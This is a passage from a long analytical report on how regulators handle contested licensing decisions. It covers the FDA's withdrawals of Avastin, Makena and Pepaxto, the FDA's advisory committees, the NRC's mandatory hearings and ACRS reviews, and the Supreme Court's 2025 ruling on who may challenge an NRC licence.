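An approval normally remains in force until the FDA issues a final order, which it can do only after any hearing. This is reasonable because CDER's proposal is only one side's view of the evidence and may be wrong. If sales stopped when CDER proposed withdrawal, patients who were doing well on the drug would have to change treatment, perhaps for nothing. The company might win two years later and find that doctors had switched to other treatments.

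Patients bear the risk of a bad drug for as long as the withdrawal case lasts. The FDA can reduce that risk by warning doctors or seeking changes to the label, and insurers can stop paying, but these measures depend on other people acting on the warning. In any licensing system, including one for AI models, the rule on whether a product stays available during the case may affect public safety more than the form of the hearing does.

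Under the exception for imminent hazards, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval before any hearing, but Secretaries seem to have used this power against only one human drug. In July 1977 Joseph Califano, Secretary of what was then Health, Education, and Welfare, suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, but he gave patients 90 days to switch to other treatments. The FDA completed the ordinary withdrawal process in November 1978.

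The imminent-hazard exception does not help when a drug's main fault is that it may not work. Makena had some known risks, but it would have been hard to call the drug an imminent hazard.

### Accelerated approval and the Avastin hearing

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious conditions before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or feel better. To get this accelerated approval, a company must show that the drug has an effect reasonably likely to predict that benefit, such as shrinking a tumour. It must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. If those trials fail, the FDA may withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than usual.

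Before 2022, that procedure included a public hearing, though not a trial. The company had 15 days to request it and another 30 to submit its evidence. A senior FDA official presided instead of an administrative law judge, and an advisory committee of outside experts asked questions and gave its opinion. The company and CDER could each name up to three people to question the speakers.

Nobody used this procedure until Genentech, a subsidiary of Roche, contested the withdrawal of Avastin's approval for breast cancer. The FDA had given Avastin accelerated approval for this use in February 2008, when it was already on the market for other cancers. In the original trial, adding Avastin to chemotherapy had delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. In later trials the delay was about one to three months, and patients did not live measurably longer in any of them. Avastin could also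 cause severe bleeding and holes in the gut.

CDER proposed withdrawing Avastin's breast cancer approval in December 2010. Only Genentech and CDER were parties to the two-day hearing the following June (FDA, 2011, *Proposal To Withdraw Approval for the Breast Cancer Indication for Bevacizumab*). The six committee members voted unanimously that Avastin was ineffective for breast cancer, that it was unsafe, and that it should lose its approval for that use. Natalie Compagni-Portis, the panel's only patient representative, said they had all wanted the drug to succeed (Medical Xpress, 2011). Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval on 18 November 2011 (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*).

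The decision took 11 months. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer if someone would pay. In July 2011 a panel from a network of leading cancer centres had voted to keep supporting its use with the chemotherapy drug Taxol, according to *FDA Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin*. Makena had only one approved use, so losing that approval took it off the market.

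### Makena's two trials

In 2003 Paul Meis and colleagues published a trial of weekly hormone injections in 463 American women who had previously given birth too early. Women who received the hormone were much less likely to have another premature birth than those who received a placebo. But the rate in the placebo group was surprisingly high, at more than half, and the trial was too small to show whether the hormone made babies healthier.

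The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval on 3 February 2011, reasoning that later births would probably mean fewer deaths and illnesses among newborns. It required the company to finish a larger trial, PROLONG, that would test this directly. The trial's two main measures were births before 35 weeks and an index of newborns who died or had serious complications. Researchers randomly assigned 1,708 women, two-thirds of them to Makena.

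| | Meis trial (2003) | PROLONG (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 463 | 1,708 |
| Where they lived | United States | Nine countries, mostly Russia and Ukraine |
| Births before 37 weeks, drug and placebo | 36% and 55% | 23% and 22% |
| Births before 35 weeks, drug and placebo | 21% and 31% | 11.0% and 11.5% |
| Newborn deaths and serious complications | No reduction shown | About 5% in both groups |

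The company announced in March 2019 that PROLONG had failed on both main measures. That October an FDA advisory committee voted 16–0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to newborns, and 13–3 that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena prevented premature births. But only nine members wanted the FDA to pursue withdrawal. The other seven wanted to leave Makena on the market while the company ran another trial.

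### Who would decide

CDER proposed withdrawing Makena's approval on 5 October 2020, and AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which then owned the drug, requested a hearing nine days later. Covis Pharma bought AMAG soon afterwards. The FDA had to decide a dispute in which one of its own centres was a party, so it kept CDER's staff apart from the officials who would decide. Janet Woodcock, the acting Commissioner, recused herself because she had worked on Makena at CDER. The chief scientist, Denise Hinton, took her place and granted the hearing in August 2021.

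Hinton appointed Celia Witten to preside. Witten was deputy director of the FDA's biologics centre, which regulates products such as vaccines and had no part in CDER's proposal. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes how she spent the next year settling arguments over documents, drafting questions for the advisory committee and asking both sides what expertise the committee should include. Commissioner Robert Califf and a new chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, would jointly make the final decision.

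This let the company argue before judges who had not already taken a position, but all of them still worked for the FDA. The FDA also ended the separation shortly before announcing the decision so that the two sides of the agency could plan what to do next, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. Members of an NRC licensing board also work for their agency, but their main job is hearing cases, whereas Witten helped to run another FDA centre.

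### The hearing of October 2022

The hearing took place online from 17 to 19 October 2022. Covis accepted that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to newborns, but argued that the trial had enrolled the wrong women. The women in PROLONG had a much lower risk of premature birth than those in the Meis trial, and differed in race, education and marital status. Only 2 percent of the PROLONG women had a short cervix, which makes premature birth more likely. Covis also questioned how doctors in Russia and Ukraine had dated earlier pregnancies.

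The company said that 87 women at especially high risk seemed to benefit from Makena. It proposed limiting the drug to such women while it studied them further.

CDER replied that PROLONG was a well-designed trial almost four times the size of the earlier one. Its analyses by race and risk level showed no effect from the drug. The 87 women were about 5 percent of the participants, and Covis had picked them out after seeing the results, using a new measure that counted a stillbirth the same way as a live birth. When CDER applied one of the company's analyses to the Meis trial, the pattern did not appear. Covis itself called its findings "hypothesis generating".

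The two sides also disagreed about what would happen after a withdrawal. Covis warned that women would turn to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and do not have to meet drug companies' manufacturing standards. It said a new trial would be easier if Makena stayed on sale. CDER thought keeping Makena approved would make the trial harder, because women might refuse to risk getting a placebo. The committee's patient representative, Ms Ellis, agreed, saying that if the drug were on the market she "would find a way to get it".

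Twenty members of the public spoke, and they disagreed. Some patients credited Makena with helping them. Milena Berhane of the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance objected that CDER was relying on a trial conducted mainly among white women in Europe, when premature birth is especially common among Black women in the United States. Elise Erickson, a nurse-midwife and researcher, replied that recommending a hormone to Black women in particular required more evidence. Adam Urato, a doctor, recalled DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women for over thirty years before its harms to their children became clear.

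The committee had fifteen voting members, ten of them practising obstetricians. It voted 15–0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit to newborns and 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective for its approved use. It voted 14–1 against keeping Makena on sale while the company ran a new trial. Several members stressed that nobody had proved the drug useless. Dr Ellenberg said they were back where they had been before anyone studied the drug, but added that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work".

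The vote for removal was much more decisive than in 2019. Three years of scrutiny of the company's explanations may have persuaded some doubters. But the panel's membership had also changed, and nine of its sixteen members were temporary, so it is unclear from the two votes how many people changed their minds.

Witten recommended withdrawal in January 2023. Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily if it could wind down sales, but CDER wanted a formal order that would remove the generic versions at the same time, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena*. On 6 April Califf and Bumpus withdrew the approvals of Makena and eight generics with immediate effect. This left women at high risk of premature birth without an approved preventive treatment, BioPharma Dive noted.

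### Where the four years went

Makena came off the market 49 months after the company announced that PROLONG had failed.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From the failed trial to CDER's proposal | March 2019 to October 2020 | 19 |
| From the proposal to the grant of a hearing | October 2020 to August 2021 | 10 |
| Preparing for the hearing | August 2021 to October 2022 | 14 |
| From the hearing to the final decision | October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 |

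The hearing took three days. Covis's predecessor had asked for an extra 30 days to submit its evidence, but the FDA had everything by 4 December 2020 and then took more than eight months to grant the hearing, so the agency was responsible for much of the delay. A faster hearing also wouldn't have shortened the 19 months before CDER proposed withdrawal.

Doctors were already prescribing the treatment less before the order. Covis reported that use had dropped by 45 percent since PROLONG's publication. Many women still received weekly injections after the only trial designed to confirm a benefit had found none.

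### What Congress changed in 2022

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act became law on 29 December 2022, ten weeks after the Makena hearing. It did not apply to withdrawals that the FDA had already proposed, so the Makena case finished under the old rules. For later cases, the Act replaced the public hearing with a written appeal and a meeting.

Before withdrawing an accelerated approval, the FDA must notify the company and explain its reasons. The company can then appeal in writing to the Commissioner or a designee, and can ask to meet whoever hears the appeal. The designee must not have taken part in the proposal to withdraw or work under anyone who did. The public can comment, and the FDA must publish a summary of the comments with its response. If the company asks, the agency must also consult an advisory committee, unless one has already considered the same issues.

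The company mainly loses the chance to question CDER's experts in public. This is a smaller loss than losing an ordinary hearing would be, because the old accelerated hearing had no independent judge or cross-examination. The public loses more, since people like the twenty who spoke at the Makena hearing now have a right only to send written comments, unless an advisory committee meets and hears from them.

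Other parts of the Act cover the period before the FDA proposes withdrawal. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Companies must also report on their trials about every 180 days (FDA, *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*). These requirements could do more to shorten the wait than the new appeal, because a late or badly designed trial can delay a proposal by years.

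### Pepaxto

The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It had granted accelerated approval in February 2021 based on results from 97 patients, with no comparison group. The company, Oncopeptides, then compared Pepaxto with another drug in 495 patients. Pepaxto did not delay the disease's progression, which the company had predicted it would, and patients who took it typically died about five months sooner than those who took the other drug, according to FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024).

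The estimated risk of death was 10 percent higher with Pepaxto, but the margin of error ran from 15 percent lower to 44 percent higher. After reclassifying 29 patients in the comparison group, Oncopeptides reported that the drug slightly delayed the disease's progression. CDER rejected this finding because the company had departed from the analysis it had agreed to beforehand. In September 2022, an advisory committee voted 14–2 that the drug's benefits did not justify its risks.

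CDER proposed withdrawal on 7 July 2023. The Commissioner chose Peter Marks, head of the biologics centre, to decide the appeal. Marks received written arguments from both sides and held a two-hour online meeting with both sides together, in which the company had 50 minutes to present its case. He withdrew the approval on 23 February 2024, 231 days after the proposal, according to the timeline in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024). Marks later said the process had worked because everyone "knew what needed to happen at the right times", Pink Sheet reported.

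But Pepaxto was an easy test. The drug was no longer on sale in the United States, as AHA's *FDA withdraws accelerated approval of myeloma drug* reported, so the company had no revenue to protect and few patients stood to lose their treatment. The advisory committee had already met, and the FDA had received the failed trial's first results in May 2021, 26 months before it proposed withdrawal. Oncopeptides caused some of that delay, because it asked the FDA to withdraw the approval in October 2021 and changed its mind three months later.

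The Act also sets no deadlines for the appeal or the decision. In draft guidance in December 2024, the FDA said it intended to convene an advisory committee whenever it was considering withdrawal, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. The meeting would give the company a public discussion before the formal process began, but it would add time not included in the 231 days.

Pepaxto still appears to be the only drug that the FDA has removed over a company's objection under the new procedure. Companies have continued to withdraw drugs themselves, as Intercept did with its liver drug Ocaliva in September 2025 after the FDA asked it to. The prospect of losing within eight months may make companies more willing to agree to withdraw, though many agreed before 2022 too. The reform doesn't affect Tavneos or the Kremers Urban tablets, because neither has an accelerated approval.

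### Too slow or too quick?

If Makena's case had moved as fast as Pepaxto's, the drug would have come off the market in May 2021, nearly two years earlier than it did. Women would have avoided nearly two years of injections with known risks, including blood clots, and insurers would have saved money. Witten also thought that leaving an ineffective treatment on the market could discourage companies from developing a better one.

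But in a faster case, the FDA would have removed the only approved treatment based on the 9–7 advisory vote of 2019. The company would have had no right to a second committee, since one had already considered the evidence. The hearing gave Covis a proper chance to explain the failed trial and let doctors and patients hear CDER's answer. This had value even though the result was the same, particularly for people who suspected the FDA of ignoring Black women.

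The defenders of Makena were right that the evidence was uncertain. PROLONG's results were compatible with anything from a 29 percent reduction in births before 35 weeks to a 26 percent increase. Once a drug is off the market, its maker also has little reason to pay for another trial, so a mistaken withdrawal may never be discovered. But accelerated approval depends on the company's promise to confirm the benefit, and companies would have little reason to run a conclusive trial if an inconclusive one were enough to keep a drug on sale.

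People still disagree about whether the FDA grants accelerated approval too readily. In April 2026 the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, called for firmer enforcement of confirmatory trials and for an advisory committee in every such review. The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include large drug companies, replied that the system was "largely working as intended", according to Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026).

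The FDA has withdrawn only three accelerated approvals over the manufacturer's objection (Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto), and CDER won all three cases. This may be because CDER proposes withdrawal only when its evidence is strong, and the advisory committees supported it each time. But senior officials may also be reluctant to overrule their colleagues, and three cases are too few to distinguish these explanations.

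## Review by experts and the public without opposing parties

The advisory committee that voted 14–1 against keeping Makena on sale could only advise the FDA, in public, on questions the agency had written. The NRC gets similar advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of part-time experts, and holds its mandatory hearing on a new reactor even when nobody objects. These procedures open an application to outside scrutiny without making anyone an intervenor, so nobody has to argue about standing or contentions. Both agencies cut them back in 2025 and 2026.

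### How an FDA advisory committee works

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. A 1972 law requires them to have balanced membership and normally to meet in public. A drug committee has about a dozen voting members, mostly academic doctors and statisticians whom the FDA appoints for several years. One member represents consumers, and a nonvoting representative of the drug industry also sits on the panel. The agency can add temporary members who know the disease.

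Federal rules prohibit panel members from taking part in a meeting that could affect their finances. Members declare their interests on a form before each meeting, and the FDA can grant a waiver if its need for someone's expertise is great enough. GAO called for more openness about how the agency makes these decisions. In April 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary moved to limit the participation of drug company employees. That removes an obvious conflict, but it may also deprive the panels of some specialised knowledge.

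Conflicts of interest used to be very common. Peter Lurie and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2006 that at least one member had disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of 221 drug committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. Excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the majority on any drug. Genevieve Pham-Kanter reported in 2014 that, in votes from 1997 to 2011, members whose only financial tie was to the drug's maker were more likely to vote for it, while members with ties to several competing companies were not.

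Before a meeting, the FDA's reviewers and the company each write a briefing paper on the evidence. The FDA normally posts both at least two business days ahead, which gives an outside statistician very little time to check a large trial. At the meeting, the company and the reviewers present their cases and answer the committee's questions. Members of the public then have about an hour to speak in the open public hearing. After that, the committee discusses the FDA's questions and votes, and each member explains their vote for the record.

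Anyone can ask to speak in the open public hearing, usually for a few minutes. The FDA asks speakers to disclose any financial relationship with the company but lets them speak even if they don't. Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2016 that roughly three in ten public speakers at the cancer drug committee between 2009 and 2014 disclosed a financial tie, and that the great majority of speakers wanted the drug approved. Because disclosure is voluntary, the true share with ties may be higher. A patient whose travel the company paid for may still describe the drug's effects honestly, but patients whom the drug harmed or did not help are less likely to have their travel paid for.

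The FDA chooses the questions its advisory committees vote on, and that choice can matter more than who sits on the committee. In November 2020 it asked its neurology committee whether one of two conflicting trials of Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. In June 2021 the agency gave Aduhelm accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help them. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that reasoning, and three members resigned in protest.

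### How often the FDA follows the vote

Joseph Daval and colleagues studied about 400 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2010 and 2021. Just over half the meetings were held to vote on a new drug's first approval, RAPS reported. The agency agreed with 97 percent of "yes" votes but only 67 percent of "no" votes, according to MedPath. Daval told a conference that the FDA approved a drug over its committee's objections about once a year, the journal AJMC reported.

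An earlier study seems to show the opposite. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross examined votes from 2008 to 2015 and reported in the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2019 that the FDA disagreed with 22 percent of recommendations. The agency was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters of those disagreements. Part of the difference between the studies may come from how long the researchers followed each drug. If the FDA turns down a drug after a favourable vote and approves it two years later, the case counts as a disagreement in a study of first decisions but as an agreement in a study with a longer follow-up. Some of the approvals that followed a "no" vote may also have come after the company supplied more evidence.

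FDA reviewers write a briefing paper and draft the questions for the committee, so members often know which way the agency is leaning before they vote. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove that committees influence the FDA, because the FDA may influence them just as much.

*FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) cites an investment bank's count in which the FDA went against three of that year's seven advisory committee votes. It approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. That is a disagreement rate of 43 percent, compared with 16 percent between 2020 and 2024, but one different decision would have lowered it to 29 percent. The rate might also rise if the agency holds fewer meetings and saves them for the drugs that divide experts most.

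### Fewer meetings on individual drugs

FDA advisory committees were reviewing fewer drugs long before 2025. They reviewed about half of new drugs in 2010 but only 6 percent in 2021, Daval said. The FDA held seven committee meetings in 2025 by September, compared with 22 in the same period of 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*. It held no more that year.

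Staff shortages caused some of the drop. Pink Sheet's *Recent And Upcoming FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* reported that the FDA laid off most of the employees who organised these meetings in its drug and biologics centres, though it called some laid-off workers back. Someone inside the agency told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer panel in May 2025.

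In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from meetings on individual drugs (Al-Faruque 2025, *This Week at FDA*). He thought these meetings were mainly useful for showing the public how the FDA worked (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). The agency had just started publishing its complete response letters soon after sending them, and he argued that this provided similar openness. He would still consult committees on general questions, such as which outcomes trials of drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy should measure.

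Robert Califf, the Commissioner who had withdrawn Makena, called this reasoning "hard to follow". He said FDA staff found it extremely useful to hear what other experts thought before making a final decision. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, similarly objected that a letter gives the FDA's own thinking rather than the outside experts' views that a meeting provides. POZ reported that Makary himself had once called it "a slap in the face to science" when the agency bypassed a panel.

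Tidmarsh's plan for general questions is sensible, because companies can avoid spending years measuring the wrong outcomes if experts settle which ones matter before trials start. But a committee on outcomes can't judge whether a particular company's trial was sound. Letters are also a poor substitute, because the FDA sends them only after it has decided not to approve a drug, so there is none to read when it is about to approve one on weak evidence. The loss therefore falls mostly on people who fear a wrongful approval, who also have no right to a hearing.

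The FDA has not abolished the meetings. Tidmarsh resigned in November 2025, and the agency resumed drug meetings in 2026 after a gap of about nine months. Its device panels also still vote on individual products. BioWorld (2026) reported that in September 2026 one panel supported Galleri, Grail's blood test for many cancers. Congress also requires the FDA, before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, either to consult a committee or to explain in its decision letter why it didn't. Writing that explanation takes far less work than holding a meeting, so the rule only slightly discourages the FDA from skipping one.

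### What the mandatory hearing used to check

The NRC's mandatory hearing and the ACRS's statutory role both came from a dispute over a fast breeder reactor planned near Detroit. In June 1956 the ACRS reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission granted the construction permit that August anyway, and at first it kept the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into the Atomic Energy Act, making its reports on licence applications public and requiring a hearing on every such application.

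The NRC gives a similar account of the hearing's purpose. Congress was worried about secrecy, partly because the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it.

When nobody contested an application, a licensing board, or in later years the Commission itself, used the hearing to check whether the staff had enough information and sound reasons for their conclusions, without repeating the whole technical review. On environmental questions, the regulations also required the board to weigh the costs and benefits independently, consider reasonable alternatives and decide whether the permit should be issued. The Atomic Energy Commission had added those duties after losing the Calvert Cliffs case, according to NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026).

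Review without opposing parties could change a licence. After the 2011 hearing on the new Vogtle reactors, the Commission added a condition requiring inspection and testing of squib valves, which use a small explosive charge to open part of the emergency cooling system. It approved the licences 4–1. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment to safety improvements prompted by the Fukushima accident.

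The public could watch the hearing but not take part, and it took up a lot of staff time just as a project was ready for its permit. In 2024 the Commission replaced the oral session with a hearing entirely in writing, based on submissions from the applicant and the staff. Morgan Lewis reports that the Commission used this process for two construction permits, one for Kemmerer Unit 1, TerraPower's sodium-cooled power reactor in Wyoming, and one for Hermes 2, Kairos Power's molten-salt-cooled test facility in Tennessee. Both designs are much less familiar than the water-cooled reactors that went through the longer process.

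### From a check on the staff to a public meeting

In 2026 the NRC dropped the check on its staff altogether. A rule that took effect on 15 May removed the requirement for environmental findings in mandatory hearings and clarified that the procedures for contested cases don't apply to these hearings. The NRC interpreted Calvert Cliffs as requiring only that a hearing treat environmental issues the same way as safety issues. Since its regulations no longer required safety findings, it concluded that they didn't have to require environmental findings either.

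The policy statement of 8 June then turned the hearing into a public meeting near the proposed site, held about 30 days after the NRC accepts the application. A trained facilitator from the agency runs the meeting, and at least one senior manager attends. The staff explain the project and the review, and the applicant may give a presentation. Members of the public then have up to three hours to comment, with a limit of five minutes each, which is enough for about 36 people if they all use their full time. The staff answer what they can on the spot, accept written comments for another two weeks, and prepare a summary that responds to the remaining questions as far as they know the answers. The policy applies both to new applications and to those already under review (NRC, 2026).

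The NRC gave several reasons for the change. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, so the regulator no longer has the job of promoting nuclear power. Commercial reactors are no longer a new technology, and anyone can read most applications and staff reviews online. The agency also cited a 1957 congressional study that supported letting the public give its views early, without having to bring a contested case.

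Three Mile Island Alert, one of the groups that opposed the Palisades restart, objected in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026) that the hearing now produces no findings and takes place before the safety review exists. It also called the NRC's claim that it no longer promotes nuclear power "fiction".

The NRC is right that residents can influence a review more easily at the start than at the end. Someone who knows that a road to the site floods every spring can tell the engineers before they write anything. But the agency could have added an early meeting and kept the later check. The staff now run the hearing that used to be a check on their work, and a board will examine their conclusions only if someone obtains a contested hearing.

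This was possible because Section 189a doesn't specify the form of a hearing. Morgan Lewis notes that the new format doesn't apply to uranium enrichment plants, whose hearings must be "on the record". If someone with the right to sue challenges the policy, a court may have to decide whether a public meeting held before the review begins is the hearing Congress meant. Bills now in both houses of Congress would abolish the mandatory hearing, which would make that question moot.

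### The reactor safeguards committee

The Atomic Energy Act requires the ACRS to advise the Commission on the hazards of reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards. The committee must also review every application to build or operate a power reactor. The Commission appoints up to 15 members, usually engineers and scientists with long experience, and they choose their own chairman. Members question the staff and the applicant, mostly in public, and then send the Commission a public letter with their conclusions. The committee wrote the safety report that the D.C. Circuit faulted in the Midland case.

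The committee has no veto, but it can raise a problem that the staff have not taken seriously enough. In the mid-1960s companies began to propose much larger reactors, and the ACRS worried that if one lost its cooling water, the molten fuel might break through the containment building. Engineers had been relying on the building to hold in radiation after any accident. The Atomic Energy Commission set up a task force on the problem in 1966 at the committee's urging, without any neighbour having to find an expert to raise it. The agency then put much more emphasis on emergency cooling systems to keep the fuel from melting, and a long national hearing in the 1970s examined whether those systems would work.

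Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to reduce the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. The agency began applying that limit well before it changed its regulations. It announced in *731st Special Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (NRC, 2025) that licensing reviews would concentrate on "truly novel and noteworthy" issues. On 12 November 2026, it announced a rule to make the narrower role permanent (press release reprinted in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule.

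The rule is due to take effect on 1 February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), it makes several changes:

- The Commission no longer has to send the committee applications to renew a reactor's licence.
- The committee stops reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years.
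- It loses the power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days.
- Its reviews no longer cover matters such as physical security or emergency plans for the area around a plant.

The Commission can still ask for a particular study. The new minimum of seven members is close to the nine who served over the past year.

Ending automatic reviews of renewals will save about 87.5 hours for each of 85 expected applications, or roughly 7,400 hours in total. Ending the research reviews will save 73,100 hours, according to Gayed (2026), *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*. Most of the saving therefore has little to do with licensing any particular reactor. Renewing an ordinary plant's license may not require a second panel of experts, but experts reviewing research look for problems that could affect many plants, such as the emergency cooling problem.

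In June the NRC cited the staff's contact with the ACRS as one reason the mandatory hearing no longer needed to check the staff's work, but five months later it narrowed what the ACRS may review. The committee will still review new reactors, so the overlap the NRC described partly remains. But its reviews no longer cover emergency planning, which held up Shoreham and Seabrook for years. If the staff misjudge an emergency plan, an intervenor may be the only outsider who can make them defend it.

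### Who controls the discussion

| | Who sets the questions | Who may speak | What the regulator owes in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | The FDA | The company, FDA staff, committee members and, for about an hour, the public | A decision with recorded reasons, or an explanation of the delay, within 90 days |
| Mandatory hearing, before June 2026 | The licensing board or the Commission | The applicant and NRC staff | A ruling on whether the staff's review was adequate |
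| Mandatory hearing, since June 2026 | The staff plan the meeting, but speakers choose their topics | Anyone, for up to five minutes | Answers to questions where the staff have them |
| ACRS | The committee, within the limits the Commission sets | The applicant, NRC staff and members; the public may comment | No general duty to follow the advice |

Speaking at any of these meetings doesn't make a person a party or give them a right to appeal. The FDA's 90-day duty under section 505 is owed to the people its decision affects, which in practice mainly means the company. A sleep researcher or a reactor's neighbour who speaks can't require anyone to respond, even to an excellent point.

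An intervenor with an admitted contention has much more control. At Claiborne, the opponents chose to ask how the company had picked its site. The ACRS would have had no reason to ask, since the question was not about the plant's safety. But expert committees have other advantages. The government pays their members, so they don't depend on whether a local group can pay an engineer, and they can examine a reactor even if nobody nearby objects.

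An opponent can also use a committee's work in a contested case. A letter in which the ACRS doubts an applicant's flood analysis would strongly support a contention about flooding. But the committee usually writes near the end of the staff's review, long after the first deadline for contentions, so the opponent would have to file a late contention, perhaps under the stricter test that the 2026 rule applies after a hearing's completion date.

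## Who can take a licensing decision to court

People who speak at a public meeting or write to an expert committee may influence a licence, but they usually can't sue if the regulator ignores them. Who can sue depends largely on a few words in each statute. A "party aggrieved" may challenge an NRC licensing order, "the applicant" may appeal against the refusal of a drug, and "any person adversely affected" may challenge the refusal of a new tobacco product. In June 2025 the Supreme Court interpreted "party aggrieved" narrowly and, two days later, interpreted "any person adversely affected" broadly.

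### The waste store in West Texas

In 2018 Interim Storage Partners asked the NRC for a licence to store used reactor fuel above ground in Andrews County, Texas, more than 300 miles from the nearest nuclear plant. The company planned to store at least 5,000 metric tons and might eventually store 40,000. The site is in the Permian Basin, a major oil-producing region.

Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the area, petitioned to intervene. The NRC accepted that the project might affect Fasken's interests. But after two days of argument on several petitions, a licensing board found that Fasken had no admissible contention, and the Commission agreed. Fasken challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that the NRC had misapplied its admission rules, not that the rules were unlawful. The court ruled against Fasken in January 2023, in a short unpublished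 order that covered its case in one paragraph, and Fasken did not appeal further.

Texas never petitioned to intervene, but Governor Greg Abbott and a state agency commented on the draft environmental statement that the NRC published in May 2020. Abbott warned that an accident or terrorist attack at the site could harm the entire country, and the agency feared that storage there would become permanent. Fasken also commented. The final statement summarised and answered the public's comments in 173 of its 684 pages. The NRC issued a 40-year licence in September 2021.

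Texas and Fasken then asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, to overturn the licence. They argued that federal law does not let the NRC license private storage away from a reactor, a point that neither Fasken's petition nor Texas's comments had raised. In 2023 the court agreed and cancelled the licence. It held that people who were not parties could challenge an agency for acting entirely outside its powers.

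### What "party aggrieved" means

The Hobbs Act of 1950 gives a "party aggrieved" by certain agency orders, including NRC licensing orders, 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review them. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit, holding 6–3 that neither Texas nor Fasken was a party.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the majority opinion, began with the word "party" in the Hobbs Act. The Administrative Procedure Act, passed four years earlier, had let any "person" aggrieved by an agency's action go to court, so Congress knew that wording and chose a narrower one. Kavanaugh then turned to section 189a, which sets out how someone becomes a party to a licensing case. Under that section, an affected person asks for a hearing and the NRC "shall admit" that person as a party. Kavanaugh concluded that only the applicant and those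 the NRC has admitted are parties.

Texas argued that its comments should make it a party, because commenting is enough to do so when an agency is writing a rule. Kavanaugh replied that the test depends on the kind of proceeding. He compared commenters to outsiders who file a brief in somebody else's lawsuit. Those outsiders may influence the judge, but they do not become parties, even if the court invited them to write.

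Opponents of an NRC licence therefore have two routes to court. If the NRC rejects their petition to intervene, they can ask a court to review the rejection, and they become parties if the court orders the NRC to admit them. If the NRC admits them, they can challenge the licence itself after the final decision. Fasken had tried the first route and lost, and the Court would not let it reopen the question of its admission in a second lawsuit.

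Kavanaugh had less sympathy for Texas, which had not tried either route. Haemer (2025), in *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste*, points out that the state would have had an easier time than Fasken. It didn't need to prove standing for a site on its own territory, it could have raised a purely legal issue, and it could have petitioned late if it had good cause. Kavanaugh's only question at oral argument was about Texas's earlier attitude to the project, and Haemer thinks he was looking for an excuse for the state's lateness. Texas's lawyer said the state had not changed its position.

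A licensing board might well have rejected Texas's legal argument anyway, because the NRC's rules have allowed private storage away from reactors since 1980 and nobody may challenge a rule in a licensing case. But Texas could then have taken the rejection to court.

### The exception for action beyond an agency's powers

The Court kept the exception on which the Fifth Circuit had relied but narrowed it sharply. The exception comes from *Leedom v. Kyne*, a 1958 labour case in which an agency had done something its statute specifically prohibited. A person with no other right to sue can use it only if the agency has acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition. An ordinary argument that the agency has misread its statute is not enough. The exception is also unavailable to anyone who had another adequate way to reach a court.

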